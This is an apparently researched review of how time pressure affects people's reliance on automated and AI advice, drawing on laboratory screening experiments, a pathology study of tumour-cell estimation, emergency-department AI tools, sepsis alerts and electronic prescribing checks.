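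The order probably mattered because it changed what people knew when they used the advice. Someone who sees the verdict first does not yet know how much of the image they will manage to search, and may then dismiss a warning because a rushed search found nothing. If the verdict comes second, they already know how thorough their search was and can use the advice for the parts they did not cover. The time limit applied to the inspection, so reading the verdict afterwards took no time away from it. Designers have proposed showing the verdict second as a safeguard in clinical software, chiefly because it makes people form their own view.

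Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, provide some support for this explanation. They showed 129 people pairs of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and asked whether each pair showed the same person. After answering, people saw the verdict of a simulated facial recognition system, which they knew to be right 92.3% of the time, and could change their answer without any time limit. They were much more likely to switch to the system's answer when they had been guessing than when they had been sure:

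| First answer | Switched to a correct verdict | Switched to a wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | 30% | 33% |
| Probably | 16% | 15% |
| Definitely | 7% | 7% |

People therefore used the system most when they needed it most, but their doubt did not help them tell its right answers from its wrong ones. They could not look at the faces again, so they could not check an answer that surprised them.

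Participants changed their answers in 17.7% of trials after a two-second look and 14.8% after a ten-second look. Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance under time pressure, but they also point out a simpler cause. Participants' first answers were right about 63% of the time after two seconds and 68% after ten, so hurried participants disagreed with the system more often and had more chances to switch. They could therefore have changed more answers without becoming more likely to defer to the system when they disagreed with it.

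Time pressure did not significantly increase the acceptance of wrong verdicts, but the system made only two errors at each speed, so a real increase in over-reliance could easily have gone undetected. On the trials with those errors, accuracy fell by 44% of its initial level after a two-second look and by 31% after a ten-second look.

### Searching less

In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) recorded how much of each image people examined. The 45 novices saw each bag for a fifth of a second before a grey cover hid it, and then had to uncover it piece by piece with a mouse. One group had 5 seconds per bag and the other had 10. In half the trials, an aid that was right 85% of the time first indicated whether the bag contained a gun or knife.

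Accuracy was 90.4% in the unhurried group and 83.7% in the hurried one. When a bag contained no weapon, hurried people stopped searching earlier and had seen less of it. But the deadline had about the same effect with and without the aid, so the researchers found no evidence that hurry made people rely on the aid more.

Rieger and colleagues suggest that people were right not to depend heavily on an aid that was no better than they were. Their argument is convincing for the unhurried group, but less so for the hurried one. The aid missed one weapon in 30 (about 3%), whereas hurried people missed roughly 15%. If they had followed every warning, they would have caught more weapons but also stopped eight in every 30 harmless bags. If a missed weapon is much worse than a needless search, the hurried group relied too little on the aid's warnings.

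The hurried participants took a different shortcut by relying on where weapons usually appeared. Most of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image, and hurried participants were 4.8 percentage points more accurate when the weapon was there than when it was elsewhere. Unhurried participants were equally accurate in both cases. People under time pressure may therefore rely on their own expectations instead of the computer's advice. A doctor who assumes that a patient has whatever is going around that week is taking a similar shortcut.

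In a later pair of experiments, Rieger and Manzey asked people to find target letters in a simulated medical image (*Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*). Time pressure made people without an aid worse at telling images with a target from images without one, but it did not have this effect on people with a highly reliable aid. People searched less when they were hurried and when they had the aid, which the researchers interpret as following the automation without checking it thoroughly.

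Reduced searching may not indicate deference, though, because hurried people search less even without an aid. As in the luggage experiments, people using the aid did worse than the aid alone, so they cannot have been following it blindly.

### Why a deadline can push either way

A deadline leaves people less time both to check advice and to take it in. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated these effects in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*. People gave an initial answer to a spatial puzzle or estimated a number of objects, then saw an AI's suggestion and gave a final answer. The researchers varied the time for each stage separately.

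People followed the AI more when they had more time to consider its suggestion. Shortening the first stage had different effects in the two tasks. People tended to keep their first answers. This suggests that people in a hurry choose whichever response takes the least effort, which is often accepting the advice when they have not yet formed a view, and is keeping their answer once they have given one.

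| Experiment | What the deadline shortened | Effect on use of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues, drones | Time to evaluate the recommendation | Dependence rose |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice first | Time for the whole puzzle | Over-reliance rose from 41% to 59% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, advice second | Time for the first answer and for reconsidering it | Over-reliance rose from 36% to 44%, a marginal change |
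| Hua and colleagues, faces | Time to see the faces | More changed answers, partly because of more disagreement |
| Rieger and colleagues, luggage | Time to search the image | No evidence of a change |
| Cao and colleagues, final stage | Time to weigh the suggestion | People followed it less |

The results for faces fit this account well. The deadline weakened people's first answers, but they could then take as long as they liked to consider a one-word verdict. Swaroop's players who answered first were hurried at both stages, with a recommended 20 seconds for reconsidering, and the effects of the two time pressures may have partly cancelled out.

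The length and form of the advice should also matter, because a paragraph of reasoning takes much longer to absorb than a red or green signal. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject advice about which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. More information about the system's reasoning helped them judge the advice correctly, but it did not remove the loss of accuracy under time pressure, possibly because they had too little time to process the extra information.

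Essay writing is a more extreme case, because using the computer's help is a large part of the work. Fu, writing for the University of Chicago, describes an experiment by Jiayin Zhi in which people wrote an argumentative essay that normally took about 20 minutes. With only 10 minutes, people who had a language model from the start wrote better essays than those who got it in the last third of the time or not at all. With 30 minutes, the result was reversed. Late help was useful to hurried luggage screeners, who needed only a moment to read a verdict, but hurried writers had only about three minutes left to read the model's suggestions and work them into an essay.

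The account does not fully explain the luggage experiments in which a brief verdict came first. Accepting the verdict was the easiest course, yet people under time pressure did not clearly depend on it more. Rieger and colleagues point out that the drone studies used much stronger time pressure, which may have left people little choice but to depend on the aid. Someone with five seconds may still believe they can do the task and keep trying, while someone with one second would give up. If so, moderate time pressure might mainly make people less accurate, and only severe time pressure would make them leave the decision to the aid.

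These experiments mostly tested students, novices and online volunteers on short, repetitive tasks, although researchers have since tested pathologists under time pressure too. If the account applies to clinicians, the effect of a deadline should depend on the kind of software. A one-line sepsis warning with a button for ordering antibiotics is quick to accept but slow to check, because the evidence is spread across the patient's chart. Time pressure should therefore make doctors accept it more often, including when it is wrong. A long AI-written assessment that arrives after the doctor has started treatment is slow to read and easy to ignore, so the greater danger is that a hurried doctor will miss a correct warning in it.

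## Pathologists estimating tumour cells under time pressure

The most direct clinical test of time pressure comes from Emely Rosbach's group at a technical university in Ingolstadt, Germany. The group asked pathologists to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells, with and without AI advice, and with and without a time limit.

Pathologists estimate the proportion of tumour cells in a sample before a laboratory tests it for mutations. If the proportion is too low, the test may miss a mutation that would have guided the choice of drugs. An overestimate is dangerous because it makes a negative result look more trustworthy than it is. An underestimate can lead to an unnecessary second biopsy, according to *Estimating Tumor Proportion in Smear Slides for Reliable Molecular Analysis*.

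Counting every cell would take too long, so pathologists estimate the percentage of tumour cells by eye. This is difficult because the percentage is based on the number of cells, not the area they cover, and large tumour cells stand out more than the small immune cells around them. Dufraing, van Krieken and colleagues (2019), in *Neoplastic cell percentage estimation in tissue samples for molecular oncology*, cite studies in which different pathologists' estimates varied by as much as 20% on average. In *The estimation of tumor cell percentage for molecular testing by pathologists* (2014), pathologists wrongly judged that a sample contained enough tumour cells in 27 of 72 observations (38%).

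### The experiment

Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) reported the first results in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*. Twenty-eight people completed the experiment online: 25 pathologists, two pathologists in training and one non-physician member of a pathology staff. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images on their own, then repeated the task with the same images two weeks later with help from an AI program. In each round, they had ten seconds per image for ten of the images and no time limit for the other ten.

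The researchers used advice from a working AI program instead of inventing it. The program was accurate on about half of the images and often badly wrong on the rest, because many of them came from different collections than its training images. Participants saw the program's percentage estimate beside the tissue, and one example each of a tumour cell and a normal cell. They could also turn on coloured dots showing how the program had classified each cell.

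*When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2024), a second paper on the same experiment, explains how the time limit was set. The researchers first calculated that a person needed about seven seconds to enter an answer. Pilot participants found this too short, so the limit became ten seconds, the average time the fastest of them took per image. When a quarter of the time remained, the screen blurred both the tissue and the AI's output. Participants could still submit an answer after the time ran out.

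| | No time limit | Ten-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.55 points | 15.29 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.74 points | 12.23 points |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Average error in negative consultations | 19.42 points | 27.79 points |

Estimates were significantly more accurate with the AI. The time limit added 1.7 percentage points to the average error when participants worked alone and 0.5 points when they had the AI, but this difference was not significant. The AI round always came second, so some of the improvement may have come from practice, although participants had two weeks to forget the images.

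### How often wrong advice misled the pathologists

The researchers counted negative consultations using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one method of DNA sequencing. They treated an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of the threshold as the true percentage. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI's help, participants changed their estimate to the AI's side of the threshold. The AI was right in 29 of these cases and wrong in 38.

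By this measure, switching to the AI's side did more harm than good, even though the average error fell. An estimate can improve a lot without crossing the threshold. For example, if the true figure is 60%, moving from 90% to 70% removes 20 points of error but does not change whether the sample is judged suitable for testing. If the true figure is 23%, moving from 22% to 27% adds only three points of error but reverses the decision.

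The 7% rate is 38 divided by all 560 estimates, including those in which the AI was right and those in which the pathologist was initially wrong. *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026) misreads it as a share of the estimates in which the pathologist started with the correct answer, and says it represents real patients. That share must be higher. Suppose the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for 150 of the 560 estimates, and the pathologist had started on the right side for 120 of those. The pathologists would then have abandoned a correct answer in 38 of 120 estimates, or 32%.

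Rosbach's group points out that 7% is similar to the rates in the older studies of negative consultations. But a rate calculated this way depends heavily on how often the software is wrong, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

As in those older studies, some of the changes may also not have been caused by the AI, because no comparison group judged the images twice without it. Pathologists who have forgotten their first estimate after two weeks will often give a different one, and near the threshold a small difference reverses the decision.

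The number of negative consultations was the same with and without the time limit, but 19 in each condition is too few to rule out an effect. By a rough calculation that treats the estimates as independent, the data are compatible with a rise or fall of about four percentage points, and a rise from 7% to 11% would matter in a busy laboratory.

The increase in severity is uncertain too. Misled pathologists made errors that were 8.4 points larger on average when they were hurried, but the size of their errors varied widely. The same kind of calculation gives a 95% confidence interval of about −4 to 21 points. Rosbach and colleagues reported these averages descriptively and did not test the difference for significance.

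### The final answer as a weighted average

The group's explanation for the larger errors is that hurried pathologists relied more on the AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach and colleagues measured this reliance by treating each final estimate as a weighted average of the pathologist's first estimate and the AI's. Rearranging the formula for the weight of advice, w, gives

F = (1 − w) × I + w × A

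where I is the first estimate, A is the AI's estimate and F is the final one. The researchers then fitted the two weights to the data, allowing for differences between participants and without forcing the weights to add up to exactly 1.

| | Weight on own first estimate | Weight on the AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All estimates | 0.55 | 0.44 |
| No time limit | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Ten-second limit | 0.50 | 0.48 |

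Suppose that a pathologist first estimates 20%, which is correct, and the AI suggests 40%. Leaving out the model's constant term, the predicted final estimates are

- without a time limit: 0.57 × 20 + 0.41 × 40 = 27.8%
- with the ten-second limit: 0.50 × 20 + 0.48 × 40 = 29.2%

Both predictions are on the wrong side of the 25% threshold, so the time limit makes an existing mistake slightly worse without creating a new one. If the AI suggests 32%, the predictions are 24.5% and 25.4%, and the time limit creates a new mistake. The time limit has this effect only when the final estimate is very close to the threshold. A small increase in reliance could therefore leave the number of negative consultations almost unchanged.

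Greater reliance cannot explain most of the increase in severity. Shifting 0.07 of the weight to the AI moves the final estimate by 7% of the gap between the pathologist's estimate and the AI's. That is 1.4 points in the first example, and would be only 7 points even if the two estimates were 0% and 100%. Among the negative consultations, average reliance also rose by only 0.07, from 0.58 to 0.65. The rest of the 8.4-point increase may be due to chance, or the AI's estimates may have happened to be further from the truth in the hurried cases.

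A separate test compared each participant's average reliance with and without the time limit, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reliance was 0.48 without the limit and 0.54 with it, a statistically significant increase. Laboratory experiments on time pressure have given conflicting results, but an increase is plausible here because reading a percentage takes less time than checking it.

However, both measures may overstate how much the pathologists deferred to the AI. In the second round, they looked again at the same tissue the AI had analysed. A pathologist who ignored the AI but made a better estimate the second time would often end up closer to the AI's figure, which the model would count as reliance. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that such weights are hard to interpret when a person and an adviser have access to the same information.

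Time pressure could make this problem worse. Participants began both rounds with the same images and timing, so the researchers compared hurried final estimates with hurried first ones. Hurried first estimates are less accurate, so they should also be a poorer guide to what the pathologist would think on a second look. The model would then give more weight to the AI even if nobody deferred to the AI more.

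The pathologists seemed to distinguish good advice from bad. The AI's figure had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than their own first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. A second look at the tissue could account for part of this difference, since someone whose first estimate was poor will usually do better the next time. But the weight of 0.30 suggests that they did not fully disregard the worse advice.

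### Experience and confidence

Reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience, from under five years to 5–10, 10–15 and over 15 years. The predicted difference between the least and most experienced groups is therefore 0.18. But only two participants had less than five years' experience, so the result comes mainly from comparing the eight people with 5–10 years and the 15 with more than 15 years.

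Self-efficacy is a person's belief in their ability to do a task. The researchers measured it by asking participants how confident they were in each of their first estimates. Reliance fell by 0.03 for each extra point on the five-point confidence scale, a result of borderline statistical significance.

By contrast, reliance was 0.08 higher for each extra point of confidence in the final estimate. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that people who feel reassured by the AI may follow it more. But participants rated their confidence after answering, so they may have felt confident because their answer was close to the AI's.

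The time limit barely affected confidence, which averaged 3.65 out of 5 without it and 3.63 with it. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that hurried people defer to software because they feel less sure of themselves. These associations also do not show who over-relied on the AI, because they combine responses to good and bad advice.

### When the pathologist and the AI make the same mistake

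False confirmation occurs when wrong AI advice appears to support a judgement that was already wrong, whereas a negative consultation begins with a correct judgement. The AI does not create the error, but it can remove the doubt that might have led someone to correct it. Rosbach and colleagues describe a study by Rikard Rosenbacke in which physicians assessed the risk of recurring ear infections. Almost none changed a wrong diagnosis that the AI had confirmed, and these cases accounted for two-thirds of the errors in the study.

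Averaging the pathologist's and the AI's estimates cannot correct the error when both are wrong in the same direction. Suppose the true percentage of tumour cells is 20% and the pathologist estimates 30%. If the AI's estimate is 10%, the simple average is correct because the errors cancel. If the AI's estimate is 35%, every weighted average lies between 30% and 35%.

The risk depends on whether people and software tend to err in the same direction. In *Tumor Cell Proportion Assessment in Advanced Non-Squamous Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer*, a Japanese study, local pathologists tended to overestimate the proportion of tumour cells. *Pre-analytical Best Practices for RNA Sequencing from Small Biopsies and Cytologic Specimens* reports that software tends to give lower and more accurate figures than unaided people. Software may therefore contradict pathologists' overestimates more often than it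 confirms them.

Rosbach's group looked for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes. They selected 216 cases in which the final estimate was more than five points off and the first, final and AI estimates all erred in the same direction. For each extra point of difference between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's. The group had expected this pattern if pathologists preferred advice that agreed with them.

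But a pathologist who always gave the AI a weight of 0.39 would produce the same result, because 61% of the gap would remain whatever its size. The researchers recognised this problem, so they compared advice within 15 points of the pathologist's wrong first estimate with advice further away. The AI's weight was 0.60 for close advice and 0.43 for distant advice.

This difference fits confirmation bias, but it could easily be chance, since the standard errors of the two weights are 0.17 and 0.06. The weight for close advice is especially imprecise because it is hard to tell which of two similar numbers a person followed. Participants were also more confident when the advice was close (3.87 out of 5, compared with 3.24). The pathologist and the AI were both wrong in these cases, although agreement is normally a good reason for confidence.

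The researchers expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias. Instead, the link, which was 0.61 overall, was weaker with the time limit (0.56) than without it (0.65). They concluded that time pressure appeared to reduce confirmation bias, perhaps because automation bias became dominant.

A simpler explanation is that hurried pathologists just gave the AI's advice more weight. If 65% of the gap remains, the AI's weight is 0.35, and if 56% remains, its weight is 0.44. The researchers found a similar increase in reliance in their other analyses. They did not compare close and distant advice separately for hurried and unhurried estimates, so their results do not show whether time pressure makes false confirmation more or less common.

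### Time pressure in a working laboratory

All three papers use the same 28 participants, so they are not independent evidence. The researchers recruited these participants through their professional network. The countdown also differs from ordinary time pressure in pathology, which comes from the number of cases waiting. A pathologist with a long queue can deal quickly with easy cases and spend longer on a difficult one, but the timer allowed ten seconds for every image. On the other hand, a ten-image test cannot reproduce the fatigue of a long day.

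The participants did not have the patients' medical histories. No patient depended on their answers, so they may have taken less care than they would at work. Evidence about stakes is too mixed to predict whether they would have relied on the AI more or less if patients had depended on their answers.

### Different safeguards for frequency and severity

How often wrong advice misleads pathologists is a separate problem from how far it moves their estimates from the true value. If all that mattered was whether a sample met the threshold for adequacy, the size of an error would often be unimportant. For example, a sample with 20% tumour cells would wrongly pass as adequate whether the pathologist estimated 28% or 60%.

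But laboratories also use the percentage of tumour cells to interpret test results, which is why the panel of pathologists convened by Dufraing and colleagues recommends estimating it in steps of 10%. If 20% of the cells are tumour cells, a mutation in one of the two copies of a gene in every tumour cell should appear in about 10% of the DNA. A laboratory that believed the figure was 60% would expect the mutation in about 30% of the DNA and, finding it in only 10%, might wrongly conclude that only some of the tumour cells carried it.

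Large errors can also be harder to catch. The panel advises pathologists to take extra care with estimates near the threshold and to discuss them with the laboratory, so an estimate of 28% should prompt a discussion, but one of 60% probably would not.

A laboratory could ask pathologists to record their own estimate before they see the AI's, as Casu proposes, so that wrong advice misleads them less often. Rosbach's experiment did not test this, because participants had made their own estimates two weeks before they returned to the images, and they then saw the AI's figure immediately.

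To limit severity, a laboratory could require a second opinion whenever the final estimate differs from the pathologist's first one by more than, say, 20 percentage points. This would miss small changes that cross the threshold, such as a move from 22% to 27%. But it would add time only for the largest changes, so it would be easier to sustain when the laboratory is busy.

Neither measure would reliably catch false confirmation. If a pathologist records a wrong estimate and the AI gives a similar one, the pathologist may not change the estimate enough to require a second opinion. To find these errors, a laboratory would have to check some cases where the pathologist and the AI agree, for example by counting the cells in a random sample of images.

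## Emergency doctors and advice they do not use

In most of the experiments on time pressure, advice appeared on the screen and people had to respond to it. An emergency doctor can leave a program unopened, close an alert without reading it, or walk away from the computer to see a patient. In a real emergency department, urgency may therefore cause under-reliance more often than over-reliance.

### A tool that doctors stopped opening

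A trial reported in October 2026 measured how often emergency doctors used Shaked, a decision support program built on several large language models. The four-week trial, published in *Nature Medicine* and summarised in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026), covered 1,138 patients in two parallel units of a busy emergency department. Doctors in one unit had access to Shaked, and those in the other worked as usual.

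The hospital was apparently Rambam Health Care Campus in Haifa, Israel. Ynetnews' *A New Era of Emergency Medicine* (2026) reports that Rambam uses a system of that name, which neurologist Shahar Shelly developed. A registry entry copied by Syfrah (2025) lists Shelly as lead investigator of a study there comparing emergency care with and without AI recommendations. The entry describes the study as observational, so the two units may have differed in more than the software.

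Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, and the researchers found no adverse events. Yet adoption among doctors fell from 68% to 30% over the four weeks. The odds that a doctor would open the program also fell by 28% with each additional hour on shift (odds ratio 0.72, 95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.83).

An effect of that size adds up quickly. Suppose a doctor opens the program for 60% of patients at the start of a shift, which is odds of 1.5. If the odds shrink by the same factor every hour, then

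- after four hours they are 1.5 × 0.72⁴ ≈ 0.40, or 29% of patients
- after eight hours they are 1.5 × 0.72⁸ ≈ 0.11, or 10% of patients

Yesil attributes the decline to fatigue, and adds that doctors stop using non-essential software when the department gets crowded. But hours worked do not directly measure fatigue or crowding. Late in a shift, doctors may also be finishing with patients whose cases they have already settled. Use may have fallen over the four weeks because the novelty wore off. The odds of use were about three times as high for radiology consultations, which suggests that doctors opened the program when they expected it to help.

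It is unclear whether patients lost anything when doctors did not use Shaked. The average stay was 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations took 9.4 minutes less in the unit with Shaked, but the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.077). The developers told Ynetnews that the system shortened admission by an hour and waits for specialists by 25 minutes, but the trial found no reduction in length of stay. Low use could have hidden a benefit, since a program that saves 20 minutes when doctors open it saves only ten on average if they open it for half their patients. Or Shaked may have added little, because an appropriate suggestion makes no difference if the doctor already planned to do the same thing.

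The trial also provides little evidence about over-reliance. If half of the patients were in the unit with Shaked and doctors opened it for half of those patients, they would have seen inappropriate advice only about three times in four weeks.

Some of the reluctance may have nothing to do with advice. Taming the SRU's *Ambient AI Scribe in the ED* describes a study of an optional AI program that drafts doctors' notes. Emergency physicians used it in 976 of 8,740 encounters (11.2%), and nine physicians accounted for 70.5% of that use. Writing notes took a median of 2 minutes 45 seconds with the program and 3 minutes 50 seconds without it, yet physicians used it mostly in the areas for less urgent patients. The program offers no diagnosis to distrust, so the effort of starting extra software may be part of the explanation, both here and in Shaked.

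### Alerts before and after the diagnosis

Born, Schwarz and colleagues give a more general account of when emergency doctors use a computer's help. Their 2024 review from the Technical University of Munich, *The role of information systems in emergency department decision-making*, covers 83 studies that compared care with and without an information system. They separated active systems, such as alerts, which appear automatically, from passive ones, such as guidelines and old records, which doctors have to look up. They also separated help given before the doctor had a working diagnosis from help given afterwards.

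| Outcomes that improved as intended | Active systems | Passive systems |
|---|---|---|
| Before a working diagnosis | 6 of 20 (30%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |
| After a working diagnosis | 35 of 40 (87%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |

Born and colleagues propose information overload as the explanation. Extra information improves decisions up to a point, after which there is too much to process and decisions get worse. A doctor meeting a new patient has to take in a great deal at once, under time pressure, and copes by recognising patterns and running through memorised checklists. An alert at that moment adds to the load, whereas a guideline the doctor chooses to look up answers a question the doctor already has.

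With a stable patient and a working diagnosis, the doctor has fewer possibilities to consider and more attention to spare for an alert. But the doctor no longer feels the need to look things up, even if the treatment plan departs from current guidelines.

The early alerts that worked fit this account fairly well. Three of the six recommended a single step, such as a lactate test, which helps show how ill a patient with an infection is. All five early alerts that failed to improve adherence to guidelines recommended several steps.

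These findings conflict with the simple claim that time pressure and uncertainty make people rely on automation. Both are greatest at the start of an emergency, when alerts had the least effect. Uncertain doctors did seem to turn to the computer, but for help they chose themselves. The claim could still be true of doctors who have already read the advice. The pathologists in Rosbach's study, who relied on the AI slightly more under time pressure, had its estimate in front of them for every image. Urgency may make doctors less likely to read advice but more likely to accept it once they have read it.

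The contrast in the review is probably weaker than the percentages suggest, because the early and late studies measured different things. Nine of the 20 outcomes for early alerts were deaths, length of stay or hospital admission, and none of these improved. An alert can change what doctors do without affecting these outcomes. Early alerts improved six of the other 11 outcomes (55%), which concerned the speed of treatment and adherence to recommended care. Late alerts improved 29 of the 32 outcomes that concerned documentation, tests and drugs (91%). Comparing only these outcomes narrows the gap between early and late alerts from 57 percentage points to 36.

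Late alerts are also easier to get right. Most apply a simple rule to an order the doctor has just placed, such as a scan that guidelines advise against. Early alerts predict a diagnosis from incomplete data, and many are false alarms. Doctors may ignore them because they are often wrong, which would be sensible. Born and colleagues did not account for the accuracy of the advice or the quality of the studies, so we cannot tell from their review whether doctors relied too little on the advice or used good judgement.

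Some early alerts do speed up treatment. The systematic review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a randomised trial in Thailand in which 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when the department had an alert, compared with about 60% under usual care. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, cites a meta-analysis of 22 emergency department studies in which the risk of death was 19% lower with sepsis alerts, although some hospitals also made other changes at the same time.

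### Most sepsis alerts are false alarms

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, one of the most widely used programs for predicting it, calculates a risk score from the patient's electronic record every 15 minutes. By August 2025, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using its second version.

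Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated model on 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases they analysed. At that setting, 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged developed sepsis. Staff would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case that would begin within the next 12 hours. Alerts were most frequent just after admission, when doctors are likely to be busiest with a new patient.

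A doctor who dismisses one of these alerts is therefore usually right. But when the model was right, its alert typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first ordered antibiotics or a relevant test, and dismissing every alert would lose that time. The sensible response also depends on the action the alert is meant to prompt. If 13% of flagged patients have sepsis, examining them all means about seven needless checks for each real case, which may well be worthwhile, whereas giving them all antibiotics would mean about seven needless courses of treatment.

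Clinicians ignore many alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (Mirugwe, 2026) reports that staff at one health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* cites research in which clinicians ignored as many as 96% of hospital alerts. These figures do not separate correct alerts from false ones, so they do not measure under-reliance.

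Doctors may also respond to an alert they do not acknowledge. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar*, 659 children had an alert at admission. Doctors formally managed only 8.2% of these children as having sepsis, but took blood cultures from 80.3%. Some doctors may have investigated because of the alert without accepting its conclusion, while others would have taken the cultures anyway.

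Other alerts arrive too late to affect the doctor's decision. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis* covers 7,084 emergency patients with suspected sepsis. In 22% of cases, the alert fired after a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Overall, the alerts did not lead doctors to order antibiotics sooner.

The best evidence that ignoring alerts increases deaths comes from TREWS, a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins. According to Kshatri, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours, after adjustment for other differences. Kshatri warns that the prompt response may not have caused the whole difference, because clinicians may respond faster when it is already clear how to treat the patient.

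Clinicians may disregard fewer alerts when the alerts are more selective. *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026) describes two emergency departments that added a language model to COMPOSER, a sepsis program. The model used clinical notes to refine the prediction in uncertain cases. Clinicians answered "no infection suspected" to 25–30% of alerts before the change and 18–22% afterwards. The time to antibiotics did not change significantly. The rejection rate alone cannot show whether the alerts became more accurate or clinicians became more willing to accept them.

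Sepsis software can also cause omission errors. The Epic model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases at each site. At their threshold, the model missed 40% of the remaining cases. These figures imply that 46% to 58% of patients with sepsis would have had no reliable warning before it began. A doctor who was reassured by the absence of an alert could miss many of these patients.

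The absence of an alert is least reassuring for the sickest patients. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran the same version of the model without showing its scores to clinicians. The chance that a patient with sepsis would score higher than one without it was 0.88 among patients whom triage staff had classed as urgent, but 0.74 among those who needed immediate care. Random scores would give 0.5. Sepsis was also ten times as common in the group that needed immediate care (18.2% compared with 1.8%).

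### How the advice reaches the doctor

Urgency is likely to cause different errors depending on whether doctors have to open the advice, receive it in an alert that interrupts them, or already have it in the patient's record.

| How the advice arrives | Example | Likely effect of urgency |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor has to open it | Shaked | Neglect of good advice |
| An alert interrupts | Sepsis warning | Neglect, or commission errors if accepting is the quickest way to clear the alert; omission errors when no alert comes |
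| The result is already in the record | Computer reading of a scan or electrocardiogram | Commission errors, or omission errors if the result is falsely normal |

Doctors who do not open a program cannot be misled by its advice, and it is unlikely to cause them to make omission errors, because it gives them no impression that the patient is well. Doctors who open it because they are unsure can still make commission errors, since they may have little basis for rejecting a wrong answer.

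If hurried people take the easiest course, as the laboratory experiments suggested, they will tend to dismiss an interrupting alert when that is easier than accepting it. They may instead accept an alert if refusing it requires a typed reason. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. Some found their alerts so unhelpful that they had stopped relying on them. These clinicians might overlook a correct alert, but they are unlikely to be reassured when none appears.

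Doctors do not have to decide to consult a result that is already in the record, and it does not interrupt them. A hurried doctor may read it along with the patient's blood pressure without considering how the software produced it. This could lead to omission errors with stroke software, for example, which looks for blocked arteries on brain scans. *Artificial intelligence in neurovascular surgery* cites an evaluation in which such software detected more than 87% of blockages in the first segment of a major brain artery but only 69.2% in the next segment. If the record says that the software found no blockage, a doctor with several patients waiting may not look for a smaller one.

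That risk is inferred from how the software performs and from the laboratory work on deadlines. The emergency studies did not compare how doctors responded to wrong results at busy and quiet times. Born and colleagues found that giving doctors access to patients' records, or making the information in them easier to read, improved 22 of 25 outcomes. But most of those systems supplied facts such as past test results, which are less likely to be wrong than a computer's diagnosis.

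A hospital could stop doctors from overlooking a program like Shaked by putting its suggestions directly into every patient's record. If 1% of suggestions are inappropriate and doctors open the program for 30% of patients, they see about three inappropriate suggestions per 1,000 patients. If the suggestions appear automatically, doctors see about ten, along with nearly 700 additional appropriate ones. Whether patients benefit depends on how often hurried doctors notice the bad suggestions and how many of the good ones change what they do.

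## Electronic prescribing with complex cases and interruptions

Most prescribing software checks each order automatically, so doctors receive its advice without asking for it. *The impact of patient information on prescribing errors* divides these checks into those that concern the prescription alone, such as a maximum dose, and those that check the drug against the patient's other medicines, allergies, kidney function or pregnancy. If an order breaks a rule, the software shows an alert. For example, it might warn a doctor who orders ibuprofen for a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, because taking both can cause serious bleeding.

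The program can check an order only against its own rules and the facts in the record. If nobody has recorded the warfarin, no alert appears, and a doctor who assumes the order is safe makes an omission error. If the record still lists warfarin that the patient stopped taking last year, the alert is false, and a doctor who follows it makes a commission error by withholding a useful painkiller. Early systems of this kind relied on fixed rules and did not show how uncertain their advice was, according to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*. A doctor who sees no alert may not know whether the program checked and found no problem or lacked the information to check.

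### An experiment with medical students

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a 2017 experiment in which David Lyell's team tested both kinds of error. On a simulated system, 120 students in the last two years of a medical degree in Australia prescribed for nine fictional patients. Each patient came with a short history and a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist rated the error of prescribing that medicine as potentially lethal for one patient, serious for five and significant for three. The analysis pooled all nine errors, so it does not show whether students took more care when the danger was greater.

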